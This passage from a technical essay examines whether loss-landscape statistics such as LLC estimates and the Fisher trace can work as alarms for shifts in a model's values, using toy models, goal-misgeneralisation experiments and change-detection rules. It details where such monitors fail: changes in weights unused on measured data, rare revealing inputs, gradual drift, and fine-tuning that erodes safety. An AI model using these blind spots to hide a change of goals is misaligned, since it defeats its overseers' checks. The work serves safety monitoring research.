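| a·x₁ + b·x₂ | b from +1 to −1, with a = 1 | +1 → −1 | 0 | ½ → ½ | 1 → 1 |
| uv·x₁ + u·x₂ | (1, 1) to (2, ½) | 1 → 2 | 0 | ½ → ½ | 2 → 4.25 |
| uv²·x₁ + u·x₂ | (0, 1) to (1, 0) | 0 → 1 | 0 | ½ → ¼ | 2 → 0 |

In the model where b moves, b has no role on any measured input, so nothing measured there depends on it. In the model where u moves, u also has a role on the measured inputs, so the landscape around them may change too. Every landscape statistic will miss a change of values confined to separate parts of the network that are never used on the measurement data, but some may detect a change that reuses shared parts.

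However, sharing does not guarantee that these measures will detect a change in behaviour. In the model with K = ½(uv − 1)², the points (2, ½) and (½, 2) have the same loss, LLC and trace, but the answer on (0, 1) is 2 at the first point and ½ at the second. The trace dips to 2 between them, so monitoring it would reveal the move only if a checkpoint were measured partway through. The trace can also change when behaviour does not. Without the term u·x₂, moving from (1, 1) to (2, ½) only rescales the parameters and changes no output on any input, yet the trace still rises from 2 to 4.25. The measured landscapes are identical with and without this term, so only a test on inputs with x₂ ≠ 0 can show which model's behaviour has changed.

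Shared weights can also drift without any training on the inputs that would reveal the change. Weight decay pulls the model along the curve uv = 1 toward the point with the smallest weights, (1, 1). A model that starts at (2, ½) will slowly move there, and its answer on (0, 1) will fall from 2 to 1, although no training example involved x₂.

It is hard to say which case a disposition in a language model would resemble. Even if a model deceives using machinery it learned from ordinary text, the part that determines when it deceives could be much smaller and might be active only on inputs that nobody measured. Changing a weight like b could then make a model that never deceived start to deceive sometimes, without changing any of the shared machinery.

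### Whether the LLC says anything about unmeasured inputs

In these small models, the answer is known by construction. For real networks, researchers have debated how informative the LLC is beyond the data it is measured on. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory cannot explain how networks generalise. He argues that a network's behaviour on new inputs depends on which weights were likely before training and on its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights, and that the theory abstracts away from both.

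His counterexample is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃·x + θ₄θ₅θ₆·x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀·x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅·x⁴.

A model is trained on one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it. Skalse claims that the LLC is lower for a complicated fit than for the simple one, and that a learner biased towards a low LLC would therefore generalise badly. If so, a low LLC would not indicate a simple function.

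One reply to an early version of the example doubted the ranking, and the LLCs are in fact tied on the single data point. At x = 1 the weight θ₁ is a term of its own in the prediction, so the error can replace θ₁ as a coordinate, and the loss is the square of that coordinate near every perfect fit. The LLC is therefore ½ for the constant, for x⁴ and for every other polynomial that passes through the point. This is worse for an alarm than the ranking Skalse described, because a learner could move from the constant to x⁴ with no change in the LLC, even though the constant gives 1 at x = 2 and x⁴ gives 16. The trace would differ between them. With half the squared error as the loss, it is 1 for the constant and 6 for x⁴, if the five weights used for x⁴ are 1 and all unused weights are 0.

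Answering in the discussion, Murfet separated two questions: how a model with more weights than it seems to need can generalise well at all, and why neural networks in particular do so on the data that people care about. He thought singular learning theory was close to settling the first but far from settling the second. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better, and the two did not disagree about the theorems.

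The main theorem on generalisation also applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Murfet explains in the AXRP interview that the expected error on such examples exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 100 and a million training examples, the excess is 0.0001. *From SLT to AIT*, a post written at Goodfire AI, lists the same-distribution requirement as a limitation of the theory and derives an upper bound on prediction error that is meant to hold on other distributions too. Even so, a bound on the average error of a Bayesian learner wouldn't show whether a particular checkpoint had changed its values.

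Another reply defended the geometric view. The polynomial example has the same symmetries at every setting of the weights, but neural networks also have symmetries that appear only at some settings. For instance, a ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function until it meets the next joint. Functions with fewer bends leave more joints free to slide, so simpler functions should have more flat directions. Skalse accepted that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks and agreed that his polynomial learner was pathological.

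That concession does little to help an alarm detect a change of values. "Always refuse such requests" and "always comply with them" are about equally simple, so a measure of simplicity would not be expected to distinguish them.

The same commenter proposed, as an ambitious hypothesis, that the loss landscape might contain all the information one would need about structure and generalisation. Skalse first answered that with infinite data the landscape does determine which function each setting of the weights computes on the data distribution. He later corrected himself, saying that it does not, even with infinite data. The correction is right because, as the refusal example shows, two different behaviours can have the same average loss, and the landscape has only that one number for each setting of the weights. Skalse allowed an exception for two-way classification without noise, if one looks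 at the loss on each input separately. In practice that means saving the individual losses, which takes few resources.

In the interview, Murfet says that the LLC would need to be used alongside other measures, such as ones that show how well a structure inside the model survives a change in the data. He also trusts changes in LLC estimates more than their absolute values, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone building an alarm that relies on those changes.

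### Two rules for matching parentheses

An experiment can test whether geometry measured on shared data distinguishes models that behave differently on other data, using a task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. Two rules fit the training data. The nesting rule accepts a string if every parenthesis has a proper partner, as in (()()). The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, in any order. The researchers left out every string on which the rules disagree, such as ))((, so each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither.

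Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training type. On 1,000 of the excluded strings, most models followed either the nesting rule or the counting rule. Depth, weight decay and the random seed all affected the outcome. For a loss-geometry alarm, the excluded strings correspond to Q, the set on which to judge behaviour, and the measurement data contain none of them.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) measured the geometry of such models. According to singular learning theory, the LLC should influence which rule training produces. If two solutions have equal loss and their LLCs differ by Δλ, the odds favouring the one with the lower LLC grow as n^Δλ, ignoring smaller terms. Wang and Murfet wanted to change those odds by changing the training data.

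For this they used susceptibilities, which measure how an estimate would respond to slightly more weight on a given training example. The susceptibility comes from the covariance between the loss on that example and the overall loss as the sampler perturbs the weights. Wang and Murfet computed it for 30 models that ranged from pure counting to pure nesting, and looked for strings that affected the two rules very differently. They found two types:

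- "almost nested" strings, which would be correctly nested but for two extra closing parentheses at the end;
- "almost equal" strings, which have two parentheses too many of one kind and in which closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the data does not tell a model which rule to follow.

They then estimated the LLCs of 15 models with the same architecture on the original data and on two enriched versions. With extra almost-nested strings, the LLC hardly changed in models that counted but rose substantially in models that nested, as the researchers had predicted. With extra almost-equal strings, the LLC fell in all the models, and far more in those that nested, although the researchers had expected it to rise in the models that counted. They suggest that their linear approximation may break down when the data changes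 this much.

Geometry therefore did distinguish the rules, using only strings on which both give the same verdict. When the mix of data changed, the LLC responded differently in models following different rules. Wang and Murfet did not test whether an LLC threshold on the original data alone could sort the models by rule. A builder could adapt the method by measuring each checkpoint on several weightings of the same data, which would require several estimates per checkpoint. However, Wang and Murfet needed models that already followed each rule to choose the weightings, and a team worried about an unknown change of values has no such models.

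They also trained 100 new models on each of the three data sets and scored them on the excluded strings, where a model that nests perfectly gets 1 and a model that only counts gets 0. The mean score was 0.310 with the original data, 0.497 with extra almost-equal strings, and 0.004 with extra almost-nested strings, where all 100 models learned to count. Changing the measured geometry in favour of one rule thus made training produce that rule more often, including in the case where the geometry had moved unexpectedly. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC on one set of inputs can carry information about behaviour on another.

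The evidence has limits for anyone building an alarm. If the formula for the odds held exactly, an LLC difference of 1 would make one rule a million times likelier than the other with a million training strings. But both rules turned up regularly with the original data, so either the difference is much smaller than 1 or training does not follow the formula closely. A small difference would be hard to detect above the noise of the estimates. The experiment also compared finished models from separate runs, whereas an alarm has to notice one model switching rules during training. And a model that uses the nesting rule processes the measured strings differently from a model that counts. The experiment is therefore like the example in which u does two jobs, and it is not evidence about a change in a weight like b, which the model would not use on the measured strings.

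Li and colleagues found a case that may be closer to that one. A third, smaller cluster of models classified the excluded strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. On training-type strings, that shortcut would accept half of those that should be rejected, but these models made almost no such errors. The proposed explanation is that a circuit for the shortcut formed early in training, and the model later learned to suppress it on training-type strings but not on others. The cluster contained only one-layer models trained without weight decay, which fits the explanation because weight decay tends to remove circuits that are no longer needed.

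Some one-layer models that ended up counting had passed through the same stage. At those checkpoints, they already had at least 99% accuracy on training-type strings, and their accuracy on the excluded strings matched the shortcut's. Their behaviour on the excluded strings then changed while their accuracy on the rest stayed near perfect. Nobody measured the loss landscape during this switch, so we don't know whether an alarm would have caught it. If the model actively suppresses the shortcut on measured strings, the weights involved affect the loss on those strings and might leave a trace in the geometry, but a shortcut that is simply inactive on them would leave none.

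Li and colleagues could often predict a model's rule without testing it on the excluded strings, but they did this by looking at attention instead of the loss. In some models, certain attention heads singled out the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones, and these models usually followed the nesting rule. Removing the heads showed that some of them worked against this rule, even though their presence predicted it. The pattern was still a useful warning sign, and the researchers found it using only strings of the type seen in training. However, they knew what to look for because they knew both rules in advance.

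## Inputs that are missing or rare in the measurement data

The transformers that matched parentheses could learn either rule because no string in their training data distinguished the two. The same can happen with goals. If the measurement data also lack the inputs on which two goals differ, an alarm can detect a switch between them only through side effects on other inputs. If the data contain a few inputs on which the goals differ, the switch affects the statistic directly, but the effect may be far too small to cross the alarm's threshold.

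### An agent that could have learned either goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to study agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that ran right did as well as one that sought the coin.

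When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

The effect of such levels depends on how far the object is from its usual place, as well as on how common the levels are. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed anywhere in a small region at the top right of a maze, it kept heading for that part of the maze until the region was quite large. If the cheese is always close to the corner, an agent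 that heads for the corner does nearly as well as one that heads for the cheese, so even many such mazes provide little evidence about which goal is right.

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often, so it can also be hard to tell from behaviour which goal an agent has learned. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it, so the researchers thought it might have collected more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. If Q consisted of such levels, a complete switch from seeking coins to running right would lower the collection rate by only about 41 percentage points, even if the agent had previously collected every coin.

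If further training turned a perfect coin-seeker into an agent that runs right, its average reward would not change on levels with the coin at the end. If 2% of the measured levels had randomly placed coins, its average reward across all the measured levels would fall by 0.02 × 0.41 × 10, or about 0.08 points out of 10. Developers could easily overlook such a drop, although including a similar share of such levels in training was enough to change what the agents learned.

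### How much weight a rare input carries

The effect of rare inputs on the geometry can be worked out in the same way. Call the inputs on which a changed value would show the revealing inputs, and let the covered fraction ε be their share of the measurement data. The Fisher information is an average over inputs, so it splits exactly into two parts:

F = (1 − ε)·F_q + ε·F_r,

where F_q is the Fisher information on the ordinary inputs and F_r is the Fisher information on the revealing ones. Take a direction v that is flat on the ordinary inputs. The first part contributes nothing along v, so the curvature there is εc, where c = vᵀF_r v is the curvature on the revealing inputs alone.

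For the true LLC, it makes no difference how small ε is. As long as ε and c are above zero, the loss rises quadratically along v and the direction contributes the full ½, because the exponent does not depend on steepness. Only a complete absence of revealing inputs removes the contribution. An estimate is different, because the estimator barely counts directions with curvature well below 1/s. Putting εc into the formula gives a contribution of

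½ · sεc / (1 + sεc).

Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10 and γ = 300 on Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of Pythia-1B. This gives s = 1/30. If c = 300, the direction contributes the following amounts, shown next to those at a resolution 300 times finer:

| Covered fraction ε | Curvature εc | Contribution at s = 1/30 | Contribution at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.250 | 0.498 |
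| 1% | 3 | 0.045 | 0.484 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.115 |

At the reported settings, the direction reaches half its full weight only when 10% of the measurement data reveals the change. If 0.1% of the data reveals it, a thousand such directions would add only about 5 to the estimate for the whole model.

The value c = 300 is an assumption, because Chen and Murfet found no published curvatures for large transformers. The nearest figure they cite is a maximum curvature of about 150 in an image-recognition network with 270,000 weights. That figure describes the loss on a whole dataset, and the curvature on a narrow set of inputs could be higher or lower.

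The curvature c also depends on how firmly the model holds the disposition. For a choice between refusing and complying, the Fisher information along a direction is g²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing and g is the rate at which the log-odds change along that direction. If p = 0.5, a curvature of 300 requires g to be about 35. If g stays the same but the probability of either refusing or complying rises to 99%, c falls to about 12. At ε = 0.1% and s = 1/30, this reduces the disposition's contribution to the estimate from 0.005 to 0.0002. A disposition may therefore affect the estimate most while p is near 0.5, and that period could fall between two checkpoints.

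A language model's loss is an average over token positions, so ε can be much smaller than the share of revealing texts. Suppose that 1% of the texts in the measurement data invite the model to conceal something, each text has 500 positions, and the model's choice shows at only five of them. The covered fraction, ε, is then 0.01%.

At a finer resolution of s = 10, the direction still contributes 0.375 when ε = 0.1%. But a larger s also makes the estimator count many other weakly curved directions, as it did in Pythia-1B, so this direction's contribution, which is at most ½, becomes a smaller part of the total. The formula also holds only while the sampler stays near the checkpoint.

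Measuring suspected revealing inputs separately is more effective. On those inputs alone ε is 1, and the same direction contributes 0.455 even at s = 1/30. This only works for changes that someone has thought of, because a team has to know which inputs to separate.

### Why an estimate hardly depends on small patterns

The mixture formula deals with one direction at a time and assumes that the loss is quadratic. Chen and Murfet prove an upper limit on how much an LLC estimate can change if the smallest patterns disappear from the data, and this limit does not require a quadratic loss.

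They define patterns using a table with a column for every possible context (the tokens so far), a row for every possible continuation, and the probability of the continuation in each cell. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, which they call modes. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations and has a strength, its singular value. In a large collection of text, one of the stronger modes linked contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another linked various contexts to a closing bracket.

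In the simplest case, a context always has the same continuation, and that continuation never follows any other context. The strength of this mode is the square root of the context's frequency, so rare patterns of this kind are weak modes. The strength is 0.01 if the context makes up 1/10,000 of the data and 0.001 if it makes up 1/1,000,000.

Next, they rank the modes by strength and drop all those beyond a cutoff χ. The result may not be a probability distribution, since some of its values can be negative. They therefore define the effective distribution as the one closest to the original in KL divergence among those that use only the retained modes. The contexts keep their original frequencies, and only the probabilities of the continuations change.

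The theorem compares two LLC estimates at the same checkpoint, one on the original data and one on the effective distribution. It requires the model to be insensitive to the difference between the two in two ways:

- replacing the original data with the effective distribution changes the gradient of the loss by less than A;
- the same replacement changes the loss itself by less than B.

Both conditions have to hold everywhere the sampler goes. In symbols, with L for the loss on the original data and L^χ for the loss on the effective distribution, they are

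‖∇L(w) − ∇L^χ(w)‖ < A and |L(w) − L^χ(w)| < B.

Let Q be a limit on how fast the loss can change as the weights move, and let M be the same kind of limit for the gradient. With a constant step size, and leaving out terms for sampling error, the difference between the two estimates is less than

nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B.

The first term arises because slightly different gradients make the two samplers drift apart, though the localising pull towards the checkpoint limits how far. The second arises because the two losses differ even at the same weights.

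With the Pythia-6.9B settings, the bound becomes 10QA/(30 − M) + 20B. Chen and Murfet consider Q < 10 reasonable, because gradients in a recent training run of large language models stayed below 10 except for rare spikes. If Q = 10 and M = 10, the bound is 5A + 20B.

The proof uses only the sizes of these differences between the two distributions, so it also applies if someone removes a small share of the inputs. Suppose the revealing inputs make up 0.1% of the data, their average loss differs from that of the other inputs by 2, and the gradients differ by 10. Then B = 0.002 and A = 0.01, and removing the revealing inputs changes the estimate by less than 0.09. This bound is well above the 0.005 from the mixture formula, but it limits the combined effect of all directions.

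### How far the theorem can be trusted

The bound holds only if M is below γ/(nβ), which is 30 at these settings. Chen and Murfet doubt that real models meet this condition, because M must be at least as large as the largest curvature, and the image network had a curvature of about 150. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit on M to 120. That is at least the right order of magnitude, but they say the condition would be unrealistic if large transformers had curvatures many times higher.

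Their adjustment also makes the estimator coarser. It lowers s from 1/30 to 1/120, so a direction with c = 300 and ε = 0.1% contributes about 0.001 instead of 0.005. Raising the limit γ/(nβ) always lowers s, because the limit equals 1/s. If every curvature is below 1/s, no direction can contribute more than ¼, which is half its full weight. The theorem therefore applies only where the estimator behaves more like a trace than like a count of constrained directions.

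The bound also requires both samplers to stay inside a fixed region where the model gives every continuation a probability above some positive minimum. It requires large batches of data at each step, although the sampling method is meant to use small ones. Chen and Murfet call this a weakness of their treatment, but expect averaging over many steps to make it less serious in practice. The chance that the bound fails also grows with the length of the run. For 100 steps, they multiply the chance of an unusually inaccurate gradient by 5,050, so that chance has to be tiny.

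They also give reasons to expect the two insensitivity conditions to hold. A model has a limited capacity to memorise, so it may have almost no gradient towards patterns beyond that capacity. A model that hasn't yet learned coarse distinctions may also have little gradient towards fine ones. Both reasons concern patterns the model has not learned, so neither applies directly to a new disposition, which the model has learned. In the example where 0.1% of inputs are revealing, A and B are small only because those inputs are rare.

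If real models violate the condition on M, the theorem doesn't guarantee that small patterns leave the estimate unchanged. But the lack of a proof that an alarm will miss these patterns is not evidence that it will detect them. The mixture formula doesn't need the condition, and it still gives small contributions at these settings.

The inverse temperature β has the same effect in both approaches. It multiplies each of the two terms in the bound, so keeping the same guarantee at a higher β requires smaller A and B, which means dropping fewer modes. At a lower β, the estimate reflects only the coarser patterns. Chen and Murfet noted in 2025 that researchers had hardly studied how LLC estimates for transformers vary with β, except when choosing settings. A team could compare LLC estimates at several values of β, but it would have to show that the sampler behaves well at each one.

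### Why training can respond to inputs that the estimate leaves out

If 0.1% or even 2% of the data barely affects an estimate, it may seem odd that such a share could change what a model pursues. The theory that Elliott and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning suggests an explanation. They describe an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over weights and updates it after every episode. Suppose it can choose between a simple policy with higher regret and a more complex policy with lower regret. If δG is the difference in regret and δλ is the difference in LLC, the learner switches to the complex policy at roughly the number of episodes n for which

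n / ln n = δλ / δG.

Rare inputs delay the switch but don't prevent it. If the two policies differ only in a share ε of episodes, and their regret in those episodes differs by g on average, then δG = εg. With an assumed g of 0.1 and a δλ of 200, close to the gap between the last two phases of the cheese experiment, the switch comes after about 20,000 episodes if the policies differ in every episode. If they differ in only 2% of episodes, it comes after about 1.4 million.

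The number n keeps growing during training, so small differences in regret add up. The corresponding number in the LLC estimator, nβ, stays fixed, at 10 for Pythia-6.9B and 1,000 in the cheese experiment. A difference that barely affects the estimate can therefore affect the outcome of long training. This argument relies on the idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that its exact relation to ordinary training is an open question. The CoinRun result is consistent with this argument, since a small share of randomised levels was enough to change which goal the agents learned.

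### A switch that left traces where both goals did equally well

The calculations so far estimate how much revealing inputs add to an estimate at one checkpoint. But an alarm compares different checkpoints on the same data, and a change of goals might also alter the geometry on ordinary inputs. Elliott and colleagues have some evidence that this happens.

The researchers' grid has 121 free cells, so there are 14,520 ways to place the mouse (the agent) and the cheese in different cells. In 120 of these, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The researchers re-estimated the LLC during training using only those 120 arrangements. Corner-seekers and cheese-seekers both have zero regret in these arrangements.

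The switch from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking was still "frequently visible" as a spike in the LLC estimate or a sudden change in its slope. Regret cannot explain this, because it did not differ between the two phases.

However, the evidence for the corner-only measurement consists of plotted curves. Elliott and colleagues give no average estimates for the two phases and no count of the runs in which the switch was visible. They report much higher variance, within and between runs, than in the ordinary measurement, which was already noisy. They could also see on the plots where each phase began, which helps in recognising a meaningful spike. An alarm would not have that information. They suggest that better sampler settings might reduce the variance, but they did not try this.

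A model with three weights shows how such a trace can arise. Let x₁ be the direction of the corner and x₂ the direction of the cheese, and let the model answer with

f = a·x₁ + bd·x₂.

In the measurement data the cheese is always in the corner, so x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the correct output is 1. A corner-seeker (a = 1, b = d = 0) and a cheese-seeker (a = 0, b = d = 1) both output 1 on this input. If the cheese is in the opposite direction from the corner, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the corner-seeker still outputs 1 but the cheese-seeker outputs −1.

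With half the squared error as the loss, K = ½(a + bd − 1)². For the corner-seeker, small changes in b or d alone make no difference, and the trace is 1. For the cheese-seeker, a change in any of the three weights affects the answer, and the trace is 3. The cheese-seeker uses one weight to read the cheese's position and the next to act on it, so damage to either makes its answer wrong even when the cheese is in the corner. At s = 1/30, the estimate is 0.016 for the corner-seeker and 0.045 for the cheese-seeker.

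The same switch can also leave no trace. If a single weight b does the work of b and d together, then f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ and K = ½(a + b − 1)². The weights can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) along a flat line, and nothing about the measured landscape changes:

| Model | Answer when the cheese is opposite the corner | Trace | Estimate at s = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·x₁ + bd·x₂ | 1 → −1 | 1 → 3 | 0.016 → 0.045 |
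| a·x₁ + b·x₂ | 1 → −1 | 2 → 2 | 0.031 → 0.031 |

The true LLC is ½ in all four cases, so the estimate changes in the first model only because it behaves like a trace at this resolution. At s = 100, the estimate would rise only from 0.495 to 0.498. A coarse resolution is worse for detecting rare inputs but can be better for detecting changes in how strongly the model depends on directions the data already constrain.

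In the cheese experiment, the real network probably resembled the first model more than the second. The network was convolutional, so it applied the same weights at every position in the grid, and the weights that detected cheese in the corner also detected it elsewhere. Most training episodes also placed the cheese at random, which strongly favored basing the whole policy on the cheese's position. Elliott and colleagues did not test which weights produced the spikes, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

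A different network could keep its old corner-seeking circuit for levels with the cheese in the corner and add a separate circuit that is active only on other levels. The switch would then not affect the estimate. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples might be more likely to add such a circuit than training in which most episodes require the new goal, but the cheese experiment provides no evidence on this.

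Elliott and colleagues propose extending the experiment to mazes, using different kinds of starting state for training and for LLC estimation. This would test whether the LLC can reflect changes in the agent's performance on kinds of state absent from training.

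## Changes too gradual to cross the threshold

When the agent in the grid switched from the corner to the cheese, the LLC curve often showed a spike or a sudden change in slope. A change in values that builds up over a whole run might produce neither, because each checkpoint could differ from the one before by less than the noise in the estimate, even if the first and last differ a lot.

An alarm can detect a slow change that moves the statistic slightly in the same direction at each checkpoint, because the small movements add up, but it can't detect a change that never moves the statistic. For example, in the model a·x₁ + b·x₂, if x₂ = 0 in all the measurement data, b could go from +1 to −1 in 100 steps of 0.02 without changing the landscape statistics at any step.

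Some real changes shift the estimate too little to justify averaging enough estimates to detect them. At the settings for Pythia-6.9B, a disposition that showed on 0.1% of the data added 0.005 to the estimate. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, a team would have to average (3/0.005)² = 360,000 estimates to put a shift of that size three standard errors from zero.

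### A shift of 10 over 100 checkpoints

Suppose each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm fires if two estimates differ by more than 4. A growing disposition raises the true value by 0.1 at each of 100 checkpoints, for a total of 10.

If the team compares each checkpoint with the one before, the difference averages 0.1. Its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, because both estimates contain an error. The chance that the difference exceeds 4 in either direction and sets off an alarm is 0.478%, compared with 0.468% if nothing were changing. Over the whole run, the drift adds an average of about 0.01 alarms. An alarm would go off in about a third of runs, nearly always because of noise.

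If the team compares each checkpoint with the first one, the average difference grows by 0.1 each time and reaches 4 after 40 checkpoints. Noise usually triggers the alarm sooner. If the team knows the starting value exactly, the alarm goes off by checkpoint 29 in more than half of runs. An error of 1 in the starting estimate shifts that point by about 10 checkpoints, so averaging many estimates of the starting value is worthwhile.

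Using a moving reference avoids alarms over slow, harmless changes, but it also misses slow, harmful ones. If the reference is the average of the previous 20 checkpoints, the expected difference settles at 1.05, however long the drift continues.

### The cumulative-sum rule

Comparing with the start uses only two estimates at a time. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, uses all the estimates so far:

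1. Estimate the normal value r of the statistic and the size of its noise from sound runs.
2. Choose a slack k, often half the smallest shift worth catching, and a threshold h.
3. Start two totals at zero. At each checkpoint, add S − r − k to the first total and r − S − k to the second, and reset any total that falls below zero to zero.
4. Investigate when either total exceeds h.

The slack pulls both CUSUM totals back towards zero while nothing is changing. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) suggests first choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate, then setting the threshold to match and checking how long detection takes. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), CUSUM gives the best possible trade-off between the time to a false alarm and the worst-case detection delay. That result is for a sudden change between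 two known distributions, so it may not hold for a slow drift of unknown size.

In the drift example, comparing with a known starting value gives one false alarm in about 15,800 checkpoints. By a standard approximation, CUSUM with k = 0.5 gives the same rate if h = 8.5. It then detects the drift sooner, but it is also far more easily set off by harmless learning:

| Rule | Average wait for a false alarm | Drift detected in half of runs | Average wait after a harmless rise of 0.5 |
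|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous checkpoint | just over 200 checkpoints | almost never because of the drift | just over 200 checkpoints |
| Compare with the start | 15,800 checkpoints | by checkpoint 29 | 4,200 checkpoints |
| CUSUM | 15,800 checkpoints | by checkpoint 18 | 93 checkpoints |

A lasting rise of 0.5 is only half the standard deviation of the noise, and ordinary training can move a statistic much further. For example, the Fisher trace in Pythia-1B fell by a median factor of 9.4. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) states more generally that if the running total already tends to rise before the change, only a very large threshold prevents frequent false alarms.

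The usual remedy is to replace the constant r with a curve that follows the statistic's normal course through training. But an error of 0.5 in that curve has the same effect as a harmless rise of 0.5, and sister runs in the cheese experiment differed by far more than that. Errors that persist from one checkpoint to the next also accumulate as a real drift would, and the figures in the table hold only if there are no such errors.

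*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* shows that harmless training can also move a model substantially. Its monitor tracks seven model traits instead of loss geometry. The researchers fine-tuned models on dangerous answers about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training moved the LLaMA model 72% as far as the dangerous training did, and the Qwen model 65% as far. The monitor still predicted much less misalignment after the harmless training, so it was using more than the distance moved. A cumulative rule based only on distance would have had little basis for distinguishing the two kinds of training.

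### Fine-tuning that bends towards sensitive weights

The simplest case is a constant drift, but a harmful change might also start almost imperceptibly and then speed up. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this to explain why training a model on harmless material, such as maths problems, can make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

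The researchers start with an argument that this should hardly ever happen, which treats fine-tuning steps as random. If only d directions in weight space matter for safety, a random step in a model with n weights has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions. With d = 100 and n = 3 billion, that is about 0.00000003. But fine-tuning steps aren't random, and the researchers argue that a path can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still bend into them.

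They take a set of requests paired with the answers developers want, and define the alignment loss as the fall in the average log-probability of those answers since fine-tuning began. They assume the starting model already matches the desired answers perfectly. For a small change Δw in the weights, the alignment loss is then about ½ΔwᵀFΔw, where F is the Fisher information on these requests. The sensitive subspace consists of the d directions in which F is largest.

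Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its Hessian. If training follows the gradient smoothly for a time t, the weights move by

−t·g + ½t²·Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term is the initial direction. The second shows how the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path, and it can point into the sensitive subspace even if g doesn't. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

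- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the part of g that lies in the sensitive subspace has a length of at most ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** the part of Hg that lies in the sensitive subspace has a length of at least γ, where F weights the directions by their sensitivity.

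Under these conditions, the weighted distance travelled in the sensitive subspace grows like ½γt². The alignment loss is half the square of that distance, so it grows like γ²t⁴/8. (The paper states the law as λγ²t⁴ up to a constant, although its γ already includes the weighting by F and its proof ends with γ²t⁴.)

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −u − κuv and the alignment loss ½λv², and start at u = v = 0. The first step changes only u, which doesn't affect the alignment loss. But as u grows, the gradient gains a component along v. After time t, u is about t and v is about ½κt², so the alignment loss grows roughly as t⁴. With λ = 100 and κ = 0.1, it is about 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. If this growth continues for a whole run, the first half produces only a sixteenth of the final loss and the last fifth produces 59%. Staying below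 an alarm threshold for the first half of a run would therefore be weak evidence that the loss will stay below it for the rest.

The sensitive subspace doesn't move in this example. Springer and colleagues also describe it as rotating during training, so a fixed list of safe directions would go out of date. However, they derive the growth law with the subspace fixed, and treat rotation as a correction that must be small compared with γ.

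The law is less well supported than the mechanism. The proof leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the lower bound doesn't follow for the early stage of training it is meant to describe. Any slight initial overlap with the sensitive subspace would also dominate at first. The degradation is inevitable, as the paper claims, only if the coupling condition holds, and the researchers did not measure that condition in any model because doing so required too much computation.

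### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues first checked whether the Fisher information is concentrated in a few directions. They computed F from the gradients on 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients from each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions. In every layer, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Part of this pattern was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

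They then fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They trained either all the weights or only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
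| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
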